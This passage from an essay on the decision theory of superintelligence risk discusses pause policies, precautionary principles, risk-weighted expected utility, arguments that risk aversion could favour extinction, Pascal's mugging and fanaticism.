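This is close to Bostrom's stopping rule. Gan's scenario begins with a total hazard of 1.386 still ahead, or a 75 percent probability of catastrophe (1 − e^(−1.386) = 0.75). A month of ordinary safety research adds 0.086 to S, while pausing for that month adds only about 0.002 of hazard. Waiting therefore reduces the total hazard by a net 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. By month 16 of an 18-month development period, waiting increases the total hazard, because the current system is already very dangerous and little hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce.

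### A ceiling on risk and a deadline for delay

A regulator who wants to slow AI development might promise that the monthly hazard will never exceed some ceiling. To keep a rival from catching up, the regulator might also promise that no level of capability will be delayed by more than a fixed number of months. Whether the regulator can keep both promises depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured. A lab can stay below the ceiling with a short delay if research is productive, but the same ceiling could require years of delay if research is weak.

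Gan works this out for a scenario based on judgments by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. The scenario starts with an AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with one that dominates top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. At full speed this takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk of an irreversible loss of human control, with three quarters of that risk in the last three months. The ceiling is just under 5 percent a month for three leading companies combined. The deadline allows a 12-month delay, giving the lab 30 months in all.

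If the lab had no safety knowledge, the state hazard of the final system would be about 57 times the ceiling. If the lab used all its computing power for safety research, and that research were as productive as the scenario assumes, bringing the hazard down to the ceiling would take 17.2 months. The lab has 30 months, so it could still reach the ceiling in time if research were only 57 percent as productive (17.2 / 30). If research were less productive than that, no policy could bring the hazard down to the ceiling within 30 months.

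Gan then describes a policy that comes fairly close to this limit. The lab does only safety research for a year, then follows the development path it would have taken at full speed. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so capability research needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest goes to safety. The lab keeps both promises under this policy if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. At exactly 69 percent, the risk of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years, but the loss comes early, and they get nothing for the first 30 months.

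Better evidence about safety research would reduce the value customers lose to caution. A regulator who was sure that the research was at least as productive as assumed could choose a plan in which the lab spends seven and a half months on safety alone and customers lose 4.1 percent of five-year value. At the assumed productivity, the risk would again be 8 percent.

The ceiling gives weak protection. A lab that stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months would run a 77 percent risk of catastrophe. The risk under Gan's policy is much lower because the hazard stays far below the ceiling for most of that time.

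All these figures follow from judgments, and Gan says that they are not estimates. The AI Futures Project judged that the risk would be 75 percent at full speed and about 40 percent if outside assessors limited each company's risk. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a year's pause at the start would produce the same reduction. The scenario is therefore not evidence that a year of safety research would reduce risk this much, because Gan assumed that it would. The 75 percent figure matters less to whether the promises are compatible. Gan reran the scenario with full-speed risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent, lowering the ceiling in proportion, and the productivity needed to keep both promises did not change.

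The policy also assumes that what researchers learn from early systems protects people from later ones. If that knowledge stays useful, a one-year pause for safety research works best at the very start, when it lowers the risk from 75 to 15 percent. If half the knowledge becomes useless along the way and stronger systems make safety research three times as productive, the pause works best if it begins after nine months, and it lowers the risk only to 27 percent.

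### When waiting costs more than it gains

Waiting also does irreversible harm, because people die of disease during the delay. Bostrom adds that humanity stays exposed to other existential risks in the meantime, and he expects these to grow as powerful technologies other than AI emerge. A temporary pause could also become permanent, so that superintelligence is never built.

Suppose that a perfect test would show whether a superintelligence is lethal, and that people would cancel the launch if it were. Let p be the catastrophe probability and c the share of the gain that they lose by waiting for the test. Waiting is worthwhile if

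p × L > (1 − p) × c × B.

If the risk is 10 percent and the loss would be five times the gain, people should wait even if the delay destroys more than half of the gain. But in Bostrom's simplest model, which counts only the remaining years of people alive now, the loss is 40 years and the gain is 1,360 years. At the same 10 percent risk, waiting is then worthwhile only if the delay destroys at most a third of 1 percent of the gain. If 2.5 percent of people die each year, that limits the wait to about seven weeks.

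The answer also depends on what people can do with the test result. If developers could use it to repair a lethal system and then launch a safe one, the same people should be willing to wait about four years. People who expect to die soon without a launch gain little from information that can only stop it.

People who also care about future generations lose very little from the delay itself. The greater risks for them are other catastrophes and a pause that never ends. Suppose that waiting ten years would cut the probability of catastrophe from 10 to 5 percent, that other dangers carry a 0.1 percent yearly risk of extinction, and that nearly all the value of the future depends on superintelligence. Launching immediately then keeps 90 percent of that value in expectation. Waiting keeps about 94 percent (0.99 × 0.95) if the launch eventually happens, so it is the better choice only if the chance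 of a permanent ban is below about 4 percent. If a future without superintelligence would be half as good, that limit rises to about 9 percent. But if the other dangers carried a 0.6 percent yearly risk, waiting would be worse even if the launch were certain to happen eventually.

Option value favours a delay that people can review, but it counts against a ban that nobody could lift, because such a ban would also be irreversible. If people reviewed the delay every year, they could launch superintelligence once they found that they were no longer learning anything useful by waiting. They would have lost the people who died during that last year, but the delay would not have permanently prevented them from building superintelligence.

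## Should the worst outcomes get extra weight?

Many people especially fear the worst outcome and think that fear is reasonable, though the case for waiting to learn more doesn't depend on it. They would refuse a gamble that might end humanity even if its expected value were somewhat higher than a safer choice's. Some economists argue that expected utility theory already gives catastrophes enormous weight if people apply it properly. Others would replace it, either with rules based mainly on the worst case or with a theory that weights each outcome partly by how it ranks among the others.

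### Losses without a limit

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, stays within expected utility theory and asks how much a society should give up to protect itself against a catastrophe when nobody knows how bad it could get. He finds that under some conditions the answer is not finite, a result economists call the dismal theorem.

Outcomes become less likely as they get worse. If their probability falls fast enough to outweigh the growing harm, the most extreme outcomes add almost nothing to the expected loss, and an analyst can leave them out. If it falls more slowly than exponentially, the distribution has what Weitzman calls a "fat tail", and leaving them out can completely change the estimate.

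Suppose a catastrophe could halve people's consumption any number of times, and that each halving doubles the harm, so that n halvings do a harm of 2ⁿ. Let the chance of exactly n halvings be 1 / (100 × n²). The chance of any catastrophe at all is then less than 2 percent, and each further halving is less likely than the one before. But the outcome with n halvings adds

2ⁿ / (100 × n²)

to the expected loss. That comes to 0.02 for one halving, 0.1 for ten, 26 for twenty and about 12,000 for thirty, and the sum grows without limit. If each further halving were only a quarter as likely as the one before, each outcome would add half as much as the last, and the total would stay small.

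Weitzman expects fat tails wherever experience is a poor guide. People learn probabilities from observation, and nobody can observe enough extreme disasters to know how quickly their probability falls as severity increases. In his climate example, he put the chance of more than 10°C of warming over about two centuries at 5 percent, and the chance of more than 20°C at 1 percent, if countries tightened climate policy only gradually. He called these figures "wildly uncertain". Averaging over this uncertainty fattens the tail, and the expected value of having slightly more to consume after a disaster becomes infinite. Taken literally, this means people should give up almost everything today to have slightly more in the worst case.

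Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, agrees that the choice of distribution matters, but concludes that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations do not meet. The theorem needs assumptions about preferences as well as probabilities. In the example above, the tail has to be fat and the harm has to keep doubling as consumption approaches zero. The assumption about harm is hard to believe, because people accept small risks of death every day for modest benefits. And if two dangerous options both had an infinite expected loss, comparing their expected losses would not show which was worse.

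Weitzman avoids the infinity by limiting how bad the worst outcome can be. His limit resembles the value governments put on preventing a death, but it applies to the end of civilisation or of the natural world as people know it. The expected loss is then finite, but it depends heavily on the limit. In the example, raising the limit from about 1,000 to about a million raises the expected loss from 1.3 to about 570. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was much more committed to his basic ideas than to the technicalities.

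Extinction limits the possible loss from superintelligence, unless some outcomes are worse. The limit is 8 billion deaths if only living people count, and 10¹⁶ lives or more on the total view. The loss L in the decision rule is therefore finite, so the theorem gives no reason to refuse every risk. It does show how much the answer depends on the value assigned to extinction, which data about AI cannot supply.

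### Choosing by the worst case

A person who distrusts all estimates of the probability of catastrophe might prefer a rule that doesn't use them, such as maximin, which is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. If the worst result of launching a superintelligence is extinction, and the worst result of holding back is a world much like today's, maximin forbids the launch, even if the risk is one in a trillion and success would cure every disease. By the same reasoning, a person who would be safe at home should never cross a quiet road, however much they would gain by crossing it.

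John Rawls used maximin in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) to choose principles for a fair society, but he thought it made sense only in special circumstances. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), turned those circumstances into conditions for taking precautions against environmental threats. He argues that people should use maximin when they have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and could face unacceptable outcomes under the other options. Gardiner adds that the threats must be realistic, so that people don't have to guard against every imaginable disaster.

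The danger from superintelligence meets some of these conditions better than others. Few people would call extinction acceptable, and enough AI researchers take it seriously to make it a realistic threat. It is less clear whether people have usable probabilities. Published estimates differ widely, but someone who thinks the risk is between 5 and 30 percent still knows a good deal about it.

Whether Gardiner's condition about gains is met depends on what superintelligence would bring. As in Jones's growth model, people who already live comfortably may care much more about better medicine than about greater wealth. Holding back assures a seriously ill person of nothing better than an early death, so Gardiner's conditions support caution much better when the expected benefit is wealth than when it is medicine.

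A further objection is that the worst case of holding back may also be extinction. A pandemic, a nuclear war or some later technology could destroy a humanity that had no superintelligence to protect it. Both options then have the same worst outcome, so maximin gives no reason to prefer either. An advocate of caution could break the tie by picking whichever option makes extinction less likely, but this requires the probabilities that maximin was supposed to make unnecessary.

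The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long objected to strong precautionary principles on similar grounds. Regulation carries risks of its own, so a rule that forbids every risky step forbids regulation too. Under his weaker catastrophic harm precautionary principle, set out in 2007, regulators should take special measures against a possible catastrophe even if they cannot estimate its probability reliably, but they should also consider what those measures cost and what dangers they create. He compares the extra spending to buying insurance. Applied to superintelligence, the principle supports spending on safety research and testing, perhaps more than a plain average would justify. It supports a ban only if the ban's own worst cases are less serious than those it is meant to prevent.

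Daniel Steel makes this requirement more precise in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He asks that precautions be proportional, meaning consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the version of the principle that recommends it does not also rule it out. It is efficient if no consistent precaution with a lighter burden would be enough.

Suppose a regulator forbids any course of action with at least a 1 percent chance of leading to extinction. Launching a superintelligence with a 10 percent risk fails this test. If other dangers carry a 0.1 percent yearly risk of extinction, and only a superintelligence could remove them, a century-long ban would leave humanity with a 9.5 percent chance of dying out. A consequentialist, who sees no deep difference between causing a disaster and failing to prevent one, should say the ban fails too. Steel's test would allow a ten-year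 delay in this example, because the risk is just under 1 percent. Efficiency would then favour the shortest pause that made the launch safe enough.

### Weighting outcomes by their rank

Maximin ignores probabilities, and expected value uses nothing else to weight outcomes. The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory between the two in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). In risk-weighted expected utility theory, a gamble with two outcomes is worth

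worst value + r(p) × (best value − worst value),

where p is the probability of the better outcome and r expresses the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected value. A risk-averse person might have r(p) = p², which gives the improvement over the worst outcome less weight than its probability would.

Suppose a gamble offers a 90 percent chance of 100 and otherwise nothing. Its expected value is 90, so a person who maximises expected value prefers it to a certain 85. With r(p) = p², the gamble scores only

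0 + 0.9² × 100 = 81,

and the person takes the 85. If there are more than two possible outcomes, the calculation starts from the worst and moves up one outcome at a time, multiplying each improvement by r of the probability of doing at least that well.

This kind of risk aversion differs from the kind in Bostrom's model, where each extra year of life is worth less than the last. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) imagines a birdwatcher named Sheila who gets the same pleasure from every new species. She can visit a reserve where she is sure to see 49 new species, or another where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The riskier trip has the higher expected value, at 50, but it seems quite rational for her to choose the certain 49. She would do so to avoid the risk of seeing none, even though she would enjoy the hundredth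 species as much as the first.

Defenders of the theory also point to the Allais paradox, which *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen 2024) describes as a lottery with 100 tickets. Many people prefer a certain million dollars to a gamble in which 89 tickets win a million, 10 win five million and one wins nothing. But they also prefer 10 tickets that win five million to 11 that win one million, when all the other tickets win nothing. The two choices differ only in what the other 89 tickets win, which is a million under both options in the first choice and nothing under both in the second. Under expected utility theory, those 89 tickets should make no difference to which option people prefer.

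Buchak's theory allows both preferences. Suppose one million dollars is worth 1 and five million is worth 2. With r(p) = p², the first gamble scores 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901, slightly less than the certain million's score of 1. In the other choice, the 10% chance of five million scores 0.1² × 2 = 0.02, more than the 11% chance of one million, which scores 0.11² = 0.0121. A supporter of expected utility can answer that someone who wins nothing in the first gamble also regrets turning down a certain million. If that regret counts as part of the outcome, the two choices no longer share the same consequences, and the preferences don't conflict with expected utility.

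The theory can be applied directly to the decision rule for superintelligence. If holding back is safe, a person with r(p) = p² should launch only if

(1 − p)² × (B + L) − L > 0,

where p is again the catastrophe probability. The highest acceptable risk is then 1 − √(L / (B + L)). With this attitude, the worse half of the possibilities gets three times the weight of the better half. Mogensen reports that Buchak considers five times the weight close to the limit of what is reasonable. The table shows how far each attitude lowers the acceptable risk.

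| Size of the loss | Expected value | Worse half counts 3 times as much | Worse half counts 5 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss equals gain | 50% | 29% | 24% |
| Loss is 49 times the gain (Aaronson's limit) | 2% | 1% | 0.8% |
| Loss of 40 years, gain of 1,360 years (Bostrom's simplest model) | 97% | 83% | 75% |
| Loss of a billion years, gain of ten years | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 200 million | 1 in 260 million |

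When the acceptable risk is already low, this kind of risk aversion lowers it only by a factor of two or three, whereas counting all future people instead of only living people changes it by a factor of many millions. Two people who disagree about whether to launch at a risk of 10 percent probably disagree about the size of the loss, and don't just have different attitudes to risk.

### When risk aversion favours extinction

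So far extinction has been the worst outcome. On the total view, a long future full of suffering would be much worse, and this can turn risk aversion against humanity's survival. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, give a simple example in which civilisation has a 70 percent chance of becoming a utopia worth +100 and a 30 percent chance of becoming a dystopia worth −100. Extinction is worth 0. The expected value of survival is

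0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = +40,

but with r(p) = p² its risk-weighted value is

−100 + 0.7² × 200 = −2.

A person who maximises expected value prefers humanity's survival, but a moderately risk-averse person prefers extinction, even though utopia is more than twice as likely as dystopia.

Pettigrew reaches the same result with a much smaller chance of a bad future. He imagines a donor who can do nothing, give to a Happy Future Fund that lowers the risk of extinction, or give to a Quiet End Foundation that works for a painless end to humanity. His model has four possible futures. He measures value in years of extraordinarily happy human life, and a long future has 10 billion people alive at any time for a billion years. The last column uses r(p) = p^1.5, a milder aversion to risk than p². Sheila would then value an even chance of seeing 100 new species as much as seeing about 35 for certain.

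| Future | Value | Probability if the donor does nothing | Weight for a risk-averse donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Long but mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | About 99% | About 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | About 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

The happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one, so it dominates the expected value. Risk aversion reverses this. It raises the happy future's tiny probability to the power of 1.5, which removes more than 99 percent of that future's weight. The miserable future is at the other end of the ranking, where the same function multiplies its weight by 1.5. The miserable future then has nearly five times the weight of the happy one, and the value of doing nothing becomes negative.

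Each donation changes the probability of extinction by one in 100,000, and the other probabilities change in proportion. By expected value, the Happy Future Fund adds about a billion happy years of life, and the Quiet End Foundation removes about as many. By risk-weighted value, the Quiet End Foundation is best and the Happy Future Fund is worst, because making extinction less likely also makes the miserable future slightly more likely.

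Pettigrew tested this ranking by varying his assumptions. The ranking stays the same even if the initial risk of extinction is much higher than 1 percent or the donation has a larger or smaller effect. Counting animals or digital minds makes no difference if it scales every future up equally, and strengthens the case for extinction if it mainly adds minds to the long futures. But art, science and other achievements might make a happy future better without making a miserable one worse. With the exponent of 1.5, Pettigrew finds that the ranking holds only if such goods multiply the value of the happy future by no more than about 2.5.

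The ranking also depends on the probability of long misery, which the model assumes is 1 in 10 million. If it were below about 1 in 24 million, the same donor should support the Happy Future Fund. Nobody can estimate such a probability to within a factor of three. The model therefore shows that moderate risk aversion *can* favour extinction, but gives little reason to think it does in the real world.

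Pettigrew does not urge anyone to act on this result. He says many readers will take it as a reason to reject the total view or consequentialism, and he remains undecided. A reader could equally take it as a reason to reject Buchak's theory, since few people who dislike risk would end humanity to avoid a 1 in 10 million chance of a terrible future.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reply that even someone who accepts the theory should look for other ways to prevent misery, such as working against permanent totalitarianism, war, poverty and factory farming. If this work reduces the chance of a miserable future as much as an extinction campaign would, it is better on any attitude to risk, because the probability moves to futures that are better than extinction.

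They also doubt that anyone could bring about extinction peacefully. Some people will always want children, so a campaign for voluntary extinction would almost certainly fail. The violent alternatives include nuclear war, engineered diseases and hurrying the development of dangerous AI. All of these could leave survivors in a miserable world, and a hostile AI might take control without killing everyone. In the 70/30 example, an attempt at extinction scores higher than −2 only if the chance of producing a dystopia instead is below about 1 percent. At 10 percent, it scores −19. Someone who fears a miserable future therefore has good reason to oppose a reckless launch, even if they would not mind a painless extinction.

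### Whose attitude to risk should count?

A stronger version of Pettigrew's argument applies even to people who are not risk-averse. Buchak holds that people choosing for others should use those others' attitudes to risk or, if they don't know them, assume the most risk-averse attitude that is still reasonable. She concludes that decisions mainly affecting future generations should be very cautious, and recommends climate policies close to those that precautionary principles support.

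Pettigrew finds her default too strict, because it would rule out a risk on someone's behalf even if there were only a one in a million chance that they would object. He would combine the attitudes of everyone affected and give the more risk-averse people extra weight. In his example, a climber must decide for a group of eight whether to attempt a dangerous stretch of mountain. They are roped together, so if she falls, everyone falls. Five would go on and three would turn back, and Pettigrew thinks she should turn back. Most people are risk-averse, and future people probably will be too, so on this principle even a donor who was happy to gamble might have to support the Quiet End Foundation.

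Mogensen argues that respect for other people's attitudes does not lead to this conclusion. A case that Pettigrew discusses brings out the difficulty. Asa and Bea are both risk-averse, and someone must choose for them between these options:

| | If the stock market rises | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Safe option | Asa 2, Bea 2 | Asa 2, Bea 2 |
| Gamble | Asa 5, Bea 0 | Asa 0, Bea 5 |

Asa and Bea would each choose the safe option. But the gamble produces a total wellbeing of 5 whatever happens, and the safe option produces only 4, so someone who maximises total wellbeing will choose the gamble under any attitude to risk, including theirs. Applying Asa's and Bea's attitudes to total wellbeing can therefore mean overruling both of them, which is hard to reconcile with respecting them.

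In *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023), a reply to an earlier draft of Mogensen's paper, Pettigrew argues that the total view determines how good each outcome is but not which attitude to risk to use. On his account, the decision maker must justify that attitude to the people affected, but not the choice that results from it. Mogensen answers that a consequentialist has no reason to offer even this justification, because someone who cares only about good outcomes has no separate duty of respect. Even if there is such a duty, it seems odd for it to require using Asa's and Bea's attitudes to risk but allow overruling what they both want.

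The alternative is to work out how good each option is for each person, using that person's own attitude to risk, and then combine the results. Mogensen thinks this fits the idea of respect much better, but the method fails for most future people. Someone who might never exist has no level of wellbeing in the outcomes where they don't exist, so nobody can calculate how good an option is for them.

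Kowalczyk and Venkatesh add that choices made today affect which attitudes to risk future people will have. They imagine a woman who can have a child in her turbulent twenties or in her settled thirties. The earlier child might be very happy or very unhappy, and would grow up to hate risk. The later child would certainly have a satisfactory life, but would grow up to love risk. Whichever child she has, that child's attitude implies that she should have made the other choice, because hating risk favors waiting and loving risk favors the gamble.

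These objections seriously weaken the claim that everyone must adopt a risk-averse attitude on behalf of future generations. They don't affect the weaker version of Pettigrew's argument, because someone who is already risk-averse and accepts the total view can reach the argument's conclusion without a principle about other people's attitudes.

### Which choice carries the worst outcome?

Whether risk aversion favours caution about AI depends on how dangerous it would be to hold back. Suppose that launching a superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of extinction and otherwise leads to a future worth 100. Without it, humanity has a 20 percent risk of extinction from other causes, but a surviving humanity would have a future worth 125, perhaps because people would keep control of their own affairs. Holding back has an expected value of 100, and launching has an expected value of 90. With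 the risk function r(p) = p², holding back scores 0.8² × 125 = 80 and launching scores 0.9² × 100 = 81. Risk aversion now favours launching because it carries the lower risk of extinction.

Futures worse than extinction can change the decision in either direction. Suppose a launch has an 85 percent chance of a future worth 100, a 10 percent chance of extinction, worth 0, and a 5 percent chance of a miserable future worth −100. Its expected value is 80. If holding back guarantees a future worth 70, someone who goes by expected value should launch. With r(p) = p², the launch scores 62.5, so a risk-averse person should hold back.

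But suppose that holding back has an 8 percent chance of ending in a permanent dictatorship worth −100, and otherwise leads to a future worth 85. Holding back still has an expected value of about 70, but its risk-weighted value falls to 56.6, so the same risk-averse person should now launch.

Risk aversion can also count against waiting. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh note that a person who follows Buchak's theory will sometimes refuse free information, and show that they may also refuse a useful new ability. In their example, civilisations on Earth and another planet will either both reach utopia or both end in dystopia, with the same 70 and 30 percent chances as before. The risk-averse inhabitants of Earth would rather have both planets empty. If they wait, there is a 50 percent chance that they will be able to prevent civilisation on the other planet before ending their own. Waiting scores −15.5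 and dying out at once scores −2, so under the theory they should not wait. The possible new ability adds a middling outcome, which reduces the weight on utopia more than the weight on dystopia. Someone who wants to delay superintelligence to learn more therefore cannot assume that a risk-averse theory will strengthen their case.

For superintelligence, the median risk estimate in the fourth AI Impacts survey was 10 percent. If other dangers carry a risk of about 1 percent over ten years, launching looks far more dangerous than waiting that long. If those figures are roughly right, and a miserable future is no more likely after a pause than after a launch, risk aversion favours a pause that makes the launch safer. It supports a permanent ban much less, because over several centuries the other dangers could add up to a greater risk than the launch.

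## Does the argument depend on tiny probabilities of enormous stakes?

A 10 percent risk of extinction is large enough to take seriously under almost any theory of choice. But some calculations in the case for caution multiply a tiny probability by enormous stakes. Bostrom multiplied 10¹⁶ future lives by a one-in-100-million reduction in risk and got 100 million expected lives. If a calculation like that can settle a decision, so can one with a far smaller probability, as long as the claimed stakes are large enough.

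### Pascal's mugging

Eliezer Yudkowsky described the problem in 2007, and Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned it into a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back twice the money tomorrow. Pascal doubts it and refuses. But he maximises expected value, and he puts no limit on the value of happy days of life, so 2,000 of them are twice as good as 1,000. The mugger keeps raising his offer until he is promising 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Suppose Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion that the mugger will deliver. The expected gain is then

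10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ = 100 happy days,

which is worth more than the wallet, so Pascal hands it over.

If the wallet is worth v and the chance of payment is p, handing it over has the higher expected value whenever the promised reward is worth more than v / p. This is an example of fanaticism, the view that any chance of a large enough good, however tiny, beats a certain modest good. Maximizing expected value leads to fanaticism whenever value has no upper limit.

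In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger wants Pascal to buy a pint and claims that £2 could decide whether a vaccine against a deadly plague gets made. Pascal gives the mugger's claims a joint probability of one in 10¹⁵. The mugger replies that if humanity is saved from the plague, it could have the long future on Earth that Bostrom estimated at 10¹⁶ lives, so buying the pint saves ten lives in expectation. Apart from the mugger's dishonesty, his argument closely resembles an appeal for donations to reduce existential risk.

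### A chain of small trades

Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every theory has to give up something, so rejecting expected value, a natural response, has drawbacks too. In their example, a dying man holds a ticket that guarantees him one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but works only 99.9 percent of the time. The man accepts, and each further trade multiplies the years by ten and the chance of getting them by 0.999.

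| Trades made | Happy years if the ticket works | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 90% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | Less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Every trade looks like a bargain, but after 50,000 of them the man will almost certainly die that night.

To see why there is no comfortable way out, start with any good that is certain. Suppose that a large enough increase in the payoff can always make up for a slight fall in its probability. Then there is a better option with a slightly lower probability, a still better one with a probability slightly lower than that, and so on down to any probability above zero. If "better than" is transitive, meaning that A is better than C whenever A is better than B and B is better than C, the last option is better than the first. A theory must therefore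 have at least one of these features:

- **Recklessness:** for any certain good and any tiny probability, some finite prize at that probability is better. This is nearly the same as fanaticism.
- **Timidity:** at some point, no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a tiny fall in its probability.
- **Non-transitivity:** each ticket is better than the one before, but the last is not better than the first.

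Beckstead and Thomas say little about denying transitivity, but they are not inclined to deny it. Someone who preferred each ticket to the one before, and the first ticket to the last, could not choose one to keep, because they would always prefer another. The devil could also charge them a small fee for each trade and keep them trading through the same tickets until they ran out of money.

The simplest way to be timid is to put an upper limit on value. Suppose 10 billion happy years come very close to that limit, and you can choose between two bets on a fair coin. The first gives 10 billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. The extra happy years add almost no value, so the extra second of misery makes the second bet worse. A limit on the total value of the world also makes the value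 of helping people depend on what has happened elsewhere. If enough good things had happened in remote galaxies, the world would be near its limit, and rescuing hundreds of millions of people from extreme poverty would barely matter.

Recklessness has its own problems. The best known involves the St Petersburg gamble, which offers a 1/2 chance of winning 2, a 1/4 chance of winning 4, a 1/8 chance of winning 8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. Whatever a player won, they would want to swap it for another play, so the gamble is better than every one of its possible outcomes. Beckstead and Thomas show that any reckless theory faces a similar problem unless it rejects the even more basic principle that one option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens. They also show that, on modest assumptions, a reckless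 person must prefer any chance of an infinite reward to every finite reward.

### The case for accepting long shots

The philosopher Wilkinson argues in *In defence of fanaticism* that the alternatives are worse. He imagines a donor who can spend $2,000 on mosquito nets, which would certainly prevent one death, or on speculative physics, which would have a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives in the far future. Wilkinson concludes that the physics is the better choice, however small the chance. He knows that most people recoil from this, but he thinks intuitions about small probabilities deserve little trust. In one study, many people considered an operation with a 1 percent risk of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk.

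One of his arguments concerns scale. Suppose Ben would give up one certain life for a one-in-a-billion chance of saving a trillion, but would never give up 1,000 certain lives for a one-in-a-billion chance of saving any number. If both numbers of lives in the trade he accepts are multiplied by 1,000, he has to refuse it, although the two trades have the same structure. Ben could be consistent by refusing to give up even the smallest certain benefit for a one-in-a-billion chance of a larger one. But then, for some pair of almost equal probabilities, he must prefer a trivial benefit at the higher probability to any benefit, however large, at the lower one.

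Wilkinson's other main argument involves the Indus Valley civilisation, which flourished about 4,000 years ago. Nobody today can affect how well its people lived, but on the total view their wellbeing is part of how good the world is. Suppose Ben is very unsure how much good or harm that history contained, and thinks extreme values are fairly likely. If his uncertainty is wide enough, the long shot is at least as likely as the safe option to reach any given total, and more likely to reach some. Even most opponents of fanaticism accept that such an option is better, so Ben should take the long shot. Yet he also knows that he would stop preferring it if archaeologists settled the matter, whatever they found, and it seems irrational to hold such a preference.

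Ben could avoid the problem if he knew enough history to rule out the extremes. When the choice is between saving one life and a one-in-a-billion chance of saving many more, the uncertainty in Wilkinson's example has to span about a billion lives. But on the total view, uncertainty about life on distant planets would create the same problem, and that uncertainty is harder to remove.

The difficulty with Wilkinson's position is that no probability is too small to matter if the stakes are large enough. He accepts that it can be better to let a billion people die than to give up one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of a large enough good. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, also argues that the intuitions against fanaticism cannot be held in full generality. He prefers an intermediate position on which a person may rank neither the long shot nor the safe option above the other. On this view, a person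 isn't obliged to pay the mugger, but paying isn't a mistake either.

### The case for ignoring them

In 1714 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed treating very small probabilities as zero. Nick Smith revived the idea in 2014, and Bradley Monton defended a version of it in 2019. Monton argues that maximising expected value is a good policy for someone who can repeat a bet until the wins and losses average out, but people live only once, and a human life is too short for that. A person who took a one-in-10¹⁵ bet every second for 80 years would have only about one chance in 400,000 of ever winning.

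Wilkinson answers that this is a better reason for ignoring long shots in one's own life than in moral decisions. How well the world goes depends on the choices of many people, and if enough of them take good long shots, some will succeed.

Smith argues that a reasonable rule must let people treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero, because nobody can calculate every probability exactly. Wilkinson objects that the cutoff needs a margin of error too. If people may ignore probabilities below one in a million, they may also ignore those below two in a million, then three in a million, and eventually all of them.

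The rule of ignoring outcomes below a probability cutoff also depends on how finely people divide up the outcomes. A 50% chance of ten happy years is far above any cutoff, but those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the cutoff. If all of them were ignored, the offer would count as worthless. Beckstead and Thomas avoid this problem by cutting off the best and worst ends of the range of outcomes and using those extremes only to break ties.

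The repaired rule still treats nearly equal probabilities very differently. If the cutoff is 1 in 100,000, a probability just below it counts for almost nothing, while one 10 percent above it can outweigh any certain good if the prize is large enough. Creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below the cutoff would be no better than creating a single life with a probability just above it. A vague cutoff might make this change less abrupt.

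A less formal response is to stop calculating. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks When Values are Huge* (2024), a reply to Beckstead and Thomas, compares the theory to a tool that people can put down when it produces paradoxes, since they managed without it for most of history. This is a sensible way to deal with a mugger, but it is less helpful to a government deciding whether to allow a superintelligence, because the stakes are huge whatever the probability and the government still has to choose.

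### When the future has no expected value

People who accept fanaticism may find that they cannot calculate an expected value at all. Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, begins with a known puzzle called the Pasadena game. A player tosses a coin until it first lands heads. The payoff is 2 if this happens on the first toss, −2 on the second, 8/3 on the third, and so on, so that the expected value would be

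1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

The sum of the terms in this order approaches 0.69. Taking two positive terms before each negative one makes the sum approach 1.04, and other orders can give any total. Since no order is the correct one, the game has no expected value.

Wilkinson argues that humanity's future may be similar. If civilisation spreads to many parts of the universe, the expansion of space will eventually carry its settlements too far apart for a disaster in one to reach another. Each settlement might die out or found new ones, and nobody can rule out a future in which new settlements appear at least as fast as old ones die. Enormous totals are then unlikely, but in Wilkinson's simplified model, the chance of exceeding a total 100 times as large is only about a tenth as great, so larger totals add more and more to the expected value. Because the lives could be good or miserable, the expected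 value is an infinite amount of happiness minus an infinite amount of misery, which is undefined.

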